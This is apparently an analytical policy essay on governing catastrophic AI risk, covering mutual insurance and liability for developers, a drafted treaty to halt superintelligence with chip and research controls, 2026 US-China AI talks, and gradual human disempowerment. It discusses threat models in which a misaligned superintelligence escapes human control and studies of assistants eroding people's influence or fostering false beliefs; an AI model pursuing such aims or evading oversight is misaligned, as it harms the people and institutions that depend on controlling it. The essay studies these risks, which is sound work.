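The financial case looks better for harms that would bankrupt a developer. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make rivals pay whatever a bankrupt developer cannot. Suppose each of six developers has $50 billion to lose from the $1 trillion harm. The $100 million precaution is still worth only $25 million a year to the developer that takes it, but it is worth a combined $125 million a year to the other five. They would have reason to demand it, or even to help pay for it. Oxford Law Blogs expects that developers would start monitoring each other and might set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have.

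People with a business interest in AI insurance wrote the September proposal. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and MATS's *Cristian Trout* lists Trout as a research fellow there. The company develops standards, audits and insurance for AI agents, and had raised $15 million when Fortune (2025) profiled it. Kvist used to work for Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, which led the MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026. Dattani is on the board of METR. A mutual would need standards, audits and risk estimates, all of which AIUC could sell to it.

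This is a reason to check their argument, and parts of it hold up well. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he researched his long article before joining AIUC and without its money. In the article, he also finds little reason to make insurance compulsory for everyday AI accidents, the market AIUC entered first.

### What happened in nuclear power

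American nuclear power is the closest precedent. In the 1950s insurers would not cover reactors, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to make private plants possible. Operators have to buy as much private insurance as they can get from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. Since 1975, if an accident costs more than that policy covers, every reactor operator has to contribute. The two layers now add up to about $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide on any further compensation. In exchange, victims of a serious accident do not have to prove that the operator was at fault.

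American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets its premiums partly by what the inspectors find. But the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened to an operator it insured. The inspections may have prevented other such accidents, but nobody has a good way to tell.

After the accident, the operators set up the two bodies that the AI proposal most resembles. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, gives each a report card and spreads good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer that accepts only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. Trout, drawing on a history by the political scientist Joseph Rees, calls the result an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

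It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from insurance. Aashish Reddy, in a blog post on AI liability, partly credits the shared payments, which gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. But operators had owed those payments since 1975 and formed neither body until after Three Mile Island. Trout infers from this that a duty to pay after a disaster may not be enough to make competitors cooperate. The operators also feared that one more accident would end their industry, and government regulators became stricter at about the same time. INPO sometimes needed the government's help. It once passed damaging information about a plant's owner to the federal regulator, and the owner's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

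The precedent is less encouraging for AI for two reasons. First, NEIL insures the operators' own plants, and an operator whose reactor melts down loses an asset worth billions, whereas a developer whose agents damage somebody else's systems still has its model and data centres. Second, the electricity companies at the time mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by telling each other what had gone wrong. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a thorough review of an incident could show a rival how a model was trained.

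### Trout's conditions

Trout collected cases in which insurers had made an industry safer and others in which they had made it more careless. He concludes that insurance can improve safety only where companies would otherwise take too little care, and then only if the insurer has both the motive and the means to change what they do. His conditions apply to leading AI developers roughly as follows:

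| What helps insurance reduce harm | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without it | Yes. They are in a race, and rivals share the benefit of their safety research |
| A few large customers, each worth inspecting | Yes |
| Policies so large that one claim would hurt the insurer | Only if the law requires them |
| Clear, strict and stable liability | No. There are few precedents, and victims often have to prove fault |
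| Harm that appears quickly and has a traceable cause | For a sudden accident, but not for slow or widely spread damage |
| Accidents rather than crimes | Partly, since criminals also misuse models |
| Dangers that insurers have already thought of | Partly |
| A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual | Not yet |
| Little competition between insurers | Not yet |

Some direct evidence supports the condition on policy size. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that covering small, frequent leaks sometimes made companies more careless. Insurance against rare and severe pollution, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced the harm. An insurer can absorb small claims while it collects data, but it can't safely wait for a huge one.

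An insurer can reduce claims by helping to prevent harm or by helping its customer avoid blame. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden, which also discourages disclosure. Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it was careless, so its insurer saves less through legal manoeuvres and has more reason to help prevent harm.

A legislature could supply several of the missing conditions. Trout recommends a law that applies to only a few leading developers and names the catastrophes they must insure against. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer, and the policy could not exclude critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. The law would also bar developers from using an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, because such a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge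 the parent.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the policy's limit. At 10%, an insurer breaks even if it pays out the full limit once every ten years. Trout expects most insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government would threaten to create a joint association of ordinary insurers, which would charge higher premiums.

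Trout was surprised to find that limited assets were not the industry's main problem. Competition and overconfident founders seemed more important to him. He asked whether a $20 billion claim would bankrupt a developer, and found that companies such as Google and Microsoft could easily pay it but several start-ups could not. It was unclear then whether Anthropic could, but it has since raised far more than $20 billion from its share offering.

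But insurers could cover at most $20 billion, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Nearly every developer has too few assets to pay for a $1 trillion harm, and the premium on the required $2 billion of cover would give them little extra reason to prevent one. Halving the chance of the harm from 0.1% to 0.05% would lower a fair premium on that cover by only 0.0005 × $2 billion = $1 million a year. If Trout's law made such a catastrophe less likely, it would do so mostly through the inspections and conditions that came with the policy.

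### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but there has been no AI catastrophe. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that insurers practise on hypothetical ones, as American insurers already do for terrorism. Terrorism cover became scarce after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so Congress required certain insurers to offer it and promised that the government would pay most of any extreme loss. Each year the Treasury now describes a hypothetical attack and requires all but small insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software.

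The exercise is cheap, since the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. Carpenter and his co-authors concede that AI disasters might be global or trigger one another, which would make them harder to estimate than a single attack. But they argue that the damage from an AI-assisted bioweapon or cyberattack would often resemble damage that insurers already study. This argument is fairly convincing for harm to people and property, but much less so for an unprecedented loss of control.

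A larger problem is that the exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, and a premium depends on both. One earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, had an estimated cost of more than $240 billion. The fair price of full coverage would be $240 million a year if such an attack happened once in a thousand years, and $2.4 billion a year if it happened once in a hundred.

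The exercise may be more useful for drawing attention to dangers that insurers have overlooked. In Trout's case studies, insurers did fairly well with risks they recognised, such as nuclear accidents, even when they had little data. They suffered ruinous losses from risks they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Even with a good estimate for the whole industry, an insurer might be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one. It would probably charge by a developer's size, such as its number of customers. Pricing by size gives a developer a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, but not to do it more safely. The insurer can also add conditions to its coverage, as cyber insurers did when they required customers to use multi-factor authentication. A mutual would be better placed to choose such conditions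 because it could borrow its members' engineers and study their near misses. But it would depend on members to share those records, and a member that expected a higher premium as a result might withhold them.

### When competitors run the insurer

A mutual would let the leading developers set their own standards. This could be dangerous under ordinary negligence law, because courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If all six members left out an expensive safeguard, none of them would look careless, and the mutual would have fewer claims to pay. Trout acknowledges that a single insurer might even oppose a member that wanted to raise the standard. Strict liability would remove the advantage of leaving out the safeguard together, because members would be liable even if they had not been careless. The case for a mutual is therefore much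 weaker without strict liability.

The members might also protect their shared reputation at the public's expense. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued its reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. A mutual that reviewed incidents in private could make such facts easier to hide, unless a regulator could read the reviews.

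Trout suggests that a government-approved mutual could be exempt from antitrust law on safety matters. The limits of that exemption would be hard to define, because a decision to hold back a dangerous model could prevent a disaster but would also shield the members' existing products from competition. The law would not require newcomers to carry insurance while they were small, but once they caught up they would need to buy it from a company that their rivals owned. A legislature could require the mutual to admit any developer that met its published standards.

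### Who pays above the limit

No mutual could cover a $1 trillion harm, so a government would probably have to help the victims. It might also rescue the developer if the economy or the armed forces depended on its models. A developer that expects the government to step in has less reason to be careful. Governments sometimes recover their costs, and Trout's brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 suggests that the companies responsible received little public aid. But those companies could pay for most of the damage, whereas a developer could not pay for most of a $1 trillion harm.

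*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes setting out the government's share of losses in advance. Developers would have to carry private liability insurance, an industry pool would pay for recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. Another option is the catastrophe bond, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that these bonds could cover losses too large for ordinary insurers and push developers towards stricter safety standards.

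What matters for prevention is whether developers pay for the government's promise before a disaster. The terrorism programme recovers some of its spending afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies in general, which careful and careless companies pay alike. Trout suggests that the government could instead charge each developer a premium that reflects its risk. In the $1 trillion example, if private insurers covered the first $20 billion and the government the remaining $980 billion, the fair yearly charges would be:

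| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private premium | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Government premium | $980 million | $490 million | $490 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

The developer would then save exactly what the precaution is worth to society, and would be willing to spend $100 million on it. But the government would have to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, which nobody can do for an event that has never happened. If the premium doesn't depend on whether the developer takes the precaution, the government can still require the precaution by law, as Shavell's theory recommends for harms that a company could never repay.

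## A proposed treaty to halt superintelligence

A government can require precautions from developers in its own country, but not from their rivals abroad. This limit matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking, because one careless project anywhere could endanger everyone. The pathway to catastrophe begins when a developer gathers enough chips and good enough methods to train such a system. If the system's aims differ from people's and nobody can stop it, the result might be human extinction. Chin expects nearly all the useful barriers against a sudden takeover to be at the start of this pathway.

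The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Four members of its governance team drafted fifteen articles for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They believe that developers won't learn in time how to give a superintelligence acceptable aims. They also think a halt by one country would achieve little. The nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped, and the next developer would probably need a couple of years if both countries did.

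### The limits on training

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

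These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over all its code and data for review and use only methods from an approved list. A technical body could exempt safe projects, such as medical software or self-driving cars.

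Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a low ceiling because they don't know at what point models become dangerous.

### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s can realistically perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so reaching the lower threshold takes them

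10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 633,000 seconds

or about a week. Reaching the upper one takes a hundred times as long, about two years. Larger groups are faster but also easier to find:

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration | Could outsiders find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
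| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Doubtful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | With great difficulty |

For all but the largest groups, the deadline comes no later than the point at which they could complete a banned run. These deadlines come from an appendix, while the treaty text itself gives states only 120 days to find and declare everything, which looks unrealistic for the smallest groups.

Investigators would use sales records, interviews with technicians, and satellite images of power lines and waste heat. One H100 draws about as much electricity as an average American home, so a very large data centre uses as much as a small city. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most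 advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them.

Chips that could report their own location and use would make many inspections unnecessary. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms that can resist tampering by a cautious state would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. If the estimate still held in late 2025, such mechanisms would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030, so a treaty signed in 2026 would have to rely on inspectors on site. MIRI's *Summary*, which describes the situation in April 2026, calls chip monitoring very promising while the supply chain is narrow, but much less so if it expands.

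American export controls may make that harder. They are meant to preserve the US lead, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip factories, which inspectors would then have to watch, and create a market for smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. If investigators missed 1% of the lower figure, those 1,000 chips could complete a banned training run in 12 days. That run would be smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, though, and a run a thousand times larger would take the same chips 32 years.

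The United States and China would also enter the treaty from unequal positions. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, while Scher and colleagues describe China's own supply chain as still emerging. The United States would therefore give up a technological lead, and China would have to trust a rival that could probably obtain more chips if training resumed.

### Why the treaty also restricts research

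Better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, historically by about a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three, at which point inspectors would have to look for home computers. A single invention can also bring roughly two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

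The draft treaty bans or controls research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling. Governments would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, track where they were employed, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. However, tens of millions of people may have some basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them might develop an entirely different AI method on ordinary computers without being noticed.

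An invented example shows how much inspection depends on these restrictions. Suppose a secret project needs 24 months, and spies or whistleblowers have a 10% chance of discovering it each month. The chance that it finishes undetected is 0.9^24, or 8%. If a better method shortens the project to eight months, that chance rises to 0.9^8, or 43%, even though the monthly chance of discovery is the same.

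Permitted uses of AI could also undermine the research ban. Running a finished model requires much less traffic between chips than training one, so inspectors could fit cables that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training them. But slower cables would not stop people from using a finished model to invent better training methods. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview found its attack on the HAWK signature scheme in 60 hours. A treaty signed now would probably have to control what people ask existing models to do, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

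### Consent, vetoes and force

Governments will accept foreign inspectors only if they believe the treaty also holds back their rivals and lets their own countries keep the benefits of AI. Members could therefore keep running existing models and buy chips from each other, while non-members could buy neither chips nor the machines to make them. The United States and China would both receive everything the technical body learned, and would continue their own spying. Whistleblowers from any country could claim asylum.

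The two countries would also form the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. If a member suspected a secret site, the council could order an inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the order needs consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. That rule would not work in a council of two, which is a reason to add members early.

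Either country could presumably block a finding that it had broken the treaty, since its own vote would be needed. The other would then have only its own means of pressure. The draft lists sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The last resort is "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an action as aggression if it was necessary and proportionate.

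The precedents in the commentary include the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, even if both countries had signed the treaty. Enforcement is therefore weaker against the two states most able to build superintelligence than against third countries. Between those two, the treaty would work mainly by exposing cheating early enough for diplomacy to stop it.

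A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A great power that had decided to leave seems unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

### Objections and replies

In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues anticipate the objection that the plan relies too heavily on AI continuing to need large amounts of computing. They see early signs that this may be changing, but reply that the treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. To counter training methods that need less computing, the draft would restrict research and lower the thresholds when necessary. The technical body's director could do so immediately for 30 days, after which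 both countries would have to agree. This may work against gradual progress, but it would probably come too late after a sudden discovery. The drafters' best argument is that waiting would make the problem worse.

Secret sites are a smaller problem at first, because a very large data centre is hard to hide and a small one would take too long to complete a banned training run. The drafters doubt that large secret state facilities existed when they wrote, but expect governments to have more reason to build them as AI becomes more important. A state could also divide its chips among many sites. If training worked as well over long distances as in one building, a hundred hidden groups of 16 chips, linked together, could complete a banned run in about a week. The ban on research into distributed training is meant to prevent this, so the strength of this objection also depends on whether governments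 can control research.

Critics may also fear the power the treaty would give governments to track researchers, collect chips in a few places and read private companies' code. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest shared control, transparency and limits on the new powers as safeguards. Their reply is good if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. It is a weaker defence of this draft, which gives two governments a veto over everyone else's AI and provides no court where a researcher or a smaller country could appeal.

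The halt would mean giving up large benefits. People would keep today's models and could develop specialised ones, but not better general-purpose models. The models that found the flaws in Firefox and HAWK were general-purpose. The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with misuse and the concentration of power. The drafters acknowledge that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough.

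Whether these costs are worth paying depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents, then, gave a lower figure. The drafters argue that 10% would be intolerable in any other field, which is true, but someone who thinks that the risk is 1% can reasonably reject the treaty. Suppose that it halves the risk of an AI catastrophe but adds a 1% risk of an equally terrible war over enforcement:

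- If the original risk is 10%, the total falls to 5% + 1% = 6%.
- If the original risk is 1%, the total rises to 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%.

The two risks balance at 2%. Anyone who considers extinction much worse than war would support the treaty at a lower figure.

Other critics would rather speed up safety research by having AI do it, possibly during a short pause. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to use. They add that nobody could be confident of having avoided both problems. Faster safety research also doesn't remove the case for limits. In Gan's model, it led racing laboratories to speed up, which cancelled part of the gain.

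### The alternatives to a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a halt with three other courses that governments could take. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI first and control its development everywhere. Under Light-Touch, companies make most of the decisions, as they did in April 2026 according to MIRI. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements:

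| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The low rating for war under a halt looks optimistic, because the draft treaty also relies in the end on sabotage and air strikes, and the threat of these is why the last scenario is rated high. Inspections and agreed rules should make an attack less likely, but they don't remove the danger.

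Under the "off switch", the more modest half of the proposal, governments would build the means to monitor chips and stop training without yet agreeing to use them. People who disagree about the risk of extinction could support this, since the same means would help prevent misuse by terrorists and others. An off switch would still require most of the inspections that a halt would, and therefore most of the same consent.

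### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Some of what followed was in writing, but the broadest claims came from officials' remarks:

| Date in 2026 | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November | White House fact sheet |
| 25 September | A channel between the two governments for AI incidents | White House fact sheet |
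| 10 November | An expected exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release | Prepared speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 19 November | The two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control | Remark by Xi in China's official account |
| 20 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent in a television interview |

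The incident channel is the most definite of these, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. California's reporting law had not covered the Hugging Face breach because of how it defined an incident, and the channel had no public definition. Even so, a channel could be valuable if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, since Beijing might otherwise take the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

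Bessent's military claim would go well beyond a 2024 understanding between the two countries that limited AI's control over nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Involving humans could mean that an officer chooses each target, or only that an officer approves a machine-generated list.

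None of this limits training, requires chips to be counted or allows inspections. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue also contains no commitment to slow AI development. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails", but the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before they met.

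Scher and colleagues sketch a path for adopting the treaty in stages. Governments would start with joint declarations and secure communication, then move to confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs, and only then accept limits and inspections. By November the two governments had agreed to set up a channel and a dialogue, which belong to the early stages. They could next exchange the locations of their largest data centres. Satellites can already find most of these, so neither side would reveal much, and each could check whether the other had been honest.

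## Gradual loss of human influence: a pathway with no single culprit

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that doesn't come from any single act a treaty could forbid, such as a training run above a certain size. Companies, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI one at a time, usually for good reasons, until people can no longer steer the institutions they live under. This pathway, which Chin calls gradual loss of control, doesn't require an AI system to rebel or anyone to plan the outcome.

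### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, cultures and states give most people at least some of what they want. People control these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

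David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, explains democracy in the same way. In an interview summarised by Wilbin, he argues that it spread through competition between countries rather than moral progress, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and were more productive.

AI could make many parts of the economy and government less dependent on people at once. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work, people will have fewer other jobs to move to. Governments could also use AI to replace police officers and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

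Each replacement makes sense to whoever chooses it. A company that keeps slower human staff may lose customers to its competitors, and AI developers face the same kind of pressure. A benefits office that answers claims in seconds serves claimants better. A lonely person may find a chatbot more patient than the neighbours.

As institutions need people less, strikes, purchases and perhaps even votes have less effect, so people may be least able to reverse their loss of influence when they most want to. In the milder outcome, they grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the worst, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count even a comfortable version as an existential catastrophe if people have permanently lost both their influence and any realistic way to restore it. They stress that delegating decisions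 to AI doesn't by itself prove such a loss, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the arrangement.

### A treasury that needs its workers less

Imagine a country that taxes wages at 37% and profits at 20%, close to the European Union averages that Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, use. Automation doubles its output but cuts total wages by a third. The other figures are invented, and the example leaves out all other taxes:

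| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on wages | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 32 |
| Workers' share of tax revenue | 74% | 32% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by 10% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Extra revenue if profits rise by 10% | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The treasury now collects 46.8 instead of 30.2. Suppose the finance minister can pay for either schools that would raise wages by 10% or power stations that would raise automated firms' profits by 10%. Before automation, the schools would have brought in almost three times as much revenue as the power stations. Afterwards, the power stations bring in more than twice as much as the schools. The minister may still choose the schools because voters want them, but no longer has a financial reason to.

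Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers need their citizens' taxes less and can use that income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Europe is a long way from this. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, wages by 2.8% and capital income by 23%. If public services keep up with demand, the government deficit rises by 0.87% of the economy's value added, mainly because income shifts to lightly taxed capital. If governments hold services at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.54%. These scenarios are not forecasts, but on the model's figures, workers' share of the revenue from taxes on wages and capital income would fall only from about 67% to 63%.

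ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, doubts that AI will destroy the tax base. It calculates that labour's share of US income would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year to reduce tax revenue, and that economic growth would make up the loss a year later. Over the past 73 years the share has fallen by only about 0.1% a year. At a similar pace, the change in the example would take centuries. But ITIF calculates how much revenue the government collects, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about who supplies it. In the example, revenue rises by more than half even though workers lose most of their importance as a source of it.

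### How one loss leads to another

The automated firms in the example could spend part of their profits on lobbying against a higher profit tax, and on media that present the tax as an attack on progress. If they succeed, they will have more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes.

Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. A government that taxes the firms heavily and pays every citizen an income prevents poverty, but it also makes citizens dependent on a state that has less need of them. A government that regulates AI-made media to protect citizens from manipulation gains power over what they read and watch.

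*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, but that effect is hard to separate from those of other causes. The spiral could just as well start with money, as it does in the example.

### Obedient machines and lawful decisions

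All the AI systems in the example may do exactly what their owners ask. The firms' models earn profits, and the treasury's model correctly predicts that power stations will bring in more revenue. Making these systems more obedient would not help the workers, who don't own them.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a small version of this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They simulated rooms in which an assistant moved boxes to help one person while a bystander pursued their own goals, and measured how much each person's actions could influence what happened next. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the rooms. The simulated bystanders couldn't adapt or complain, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often this would happen in real workplaces. The results also depended strongly on the assistant's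 objective, which suggests that developers could reduce the effect if owners accepted an assistant that took other people into account.

People may also give up influence willingly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

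Users rated these conversations more highly than average. This fits the premise that people may welcome a replacement that reduces their influence, and training models on user approval could make the problem worse. But the study covers individuals rather than institutions, and severe cases were rare, which is some comfort. Two of its four authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Liability doesn't help much, because it requires a defendant whose conduct caused a particular harm. If 10,000 firms in the example lawfully replaced their staff, each could say that keeping its own workers would have changed almost nothing. The minister broke no law by building power stations. A citizen who sued might even be richer than before and would struggle to put a price on lost influence. Under strict liability, the citizen wouldn't have to prove carelessness but would still have to show who caused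 the loss. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to assign liability for AI agents, considers the objection that its plan would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies that critics must reckon with AI's growing importance in the economy, which may be true but doesn't give anyone a legal claim for lost influence.

### Measures and who could adopt them

Each of the proposed measures would do something different in the example:

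| Measure | Who could adopt it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI delegates that argue for citizens, and official systems that explain their advice | Developers, government buyers | Citizens could find out why the schools lost, and object |
| Higher taxes on profits or AI use | Legislatures | More money for schools, but more dependence on automated firms |
| Shares in automated firms for every citizen | Legislatures | Shares that paid out an eighth of the profits would replace the lost wages |
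| Regular statistics on human influence | Statistical offices | A warning as workers' share of revenue fell |
| Decisions reserved for people | Legislatures, courts, armies | Elected politicians could still overrule the treasury's model |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Influence is hard to measure even for one person with an AI adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) finds that one existing measure doesn't distinguish control from good luck. Another, the kind Yang and colleagues used, doesn't show whether people can still get what they want.

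Tax proposals are further along. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several from the United States, including businessman Mark Cuban's proposal for a federal charge per token and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal for a 3% levy on revenue from model use. A country that imports its AI may struggle to tax the profits. In the paper's simulation, foreigners come to own between about 70% and nearly all of the capital stock, depending on whether AI profits grow with automation.

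Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect governments to shift the main tax burden away from labour, and later perhaps to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate. Their *Public Finance in the Age of AI* suggests relying mainly on consumption taxes in the first stage. A consumption tax has a political advantage over a tax on AI use, because it gives the treasury a reason to want citizens to have money to spend. This advantage disappears if most of that money comes from the treasury.

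Owning equity could give citizens an income that doesn't depend on yearly government budgets. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses universal basic capital, a proposal to give every citizen an equity stake. Dividends can replace wages, but not the influence workers have because they can strike. Citizens would therefore keep more influence by voting their own shares than through a fund whose managers the government appoints.

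To protect human decisions in government, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems expire automatically, that independent boards can withdraw permission to use a system, and that governments report publicly on how they use AI. A human signature alone wouldn't be enough, because an official who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each.

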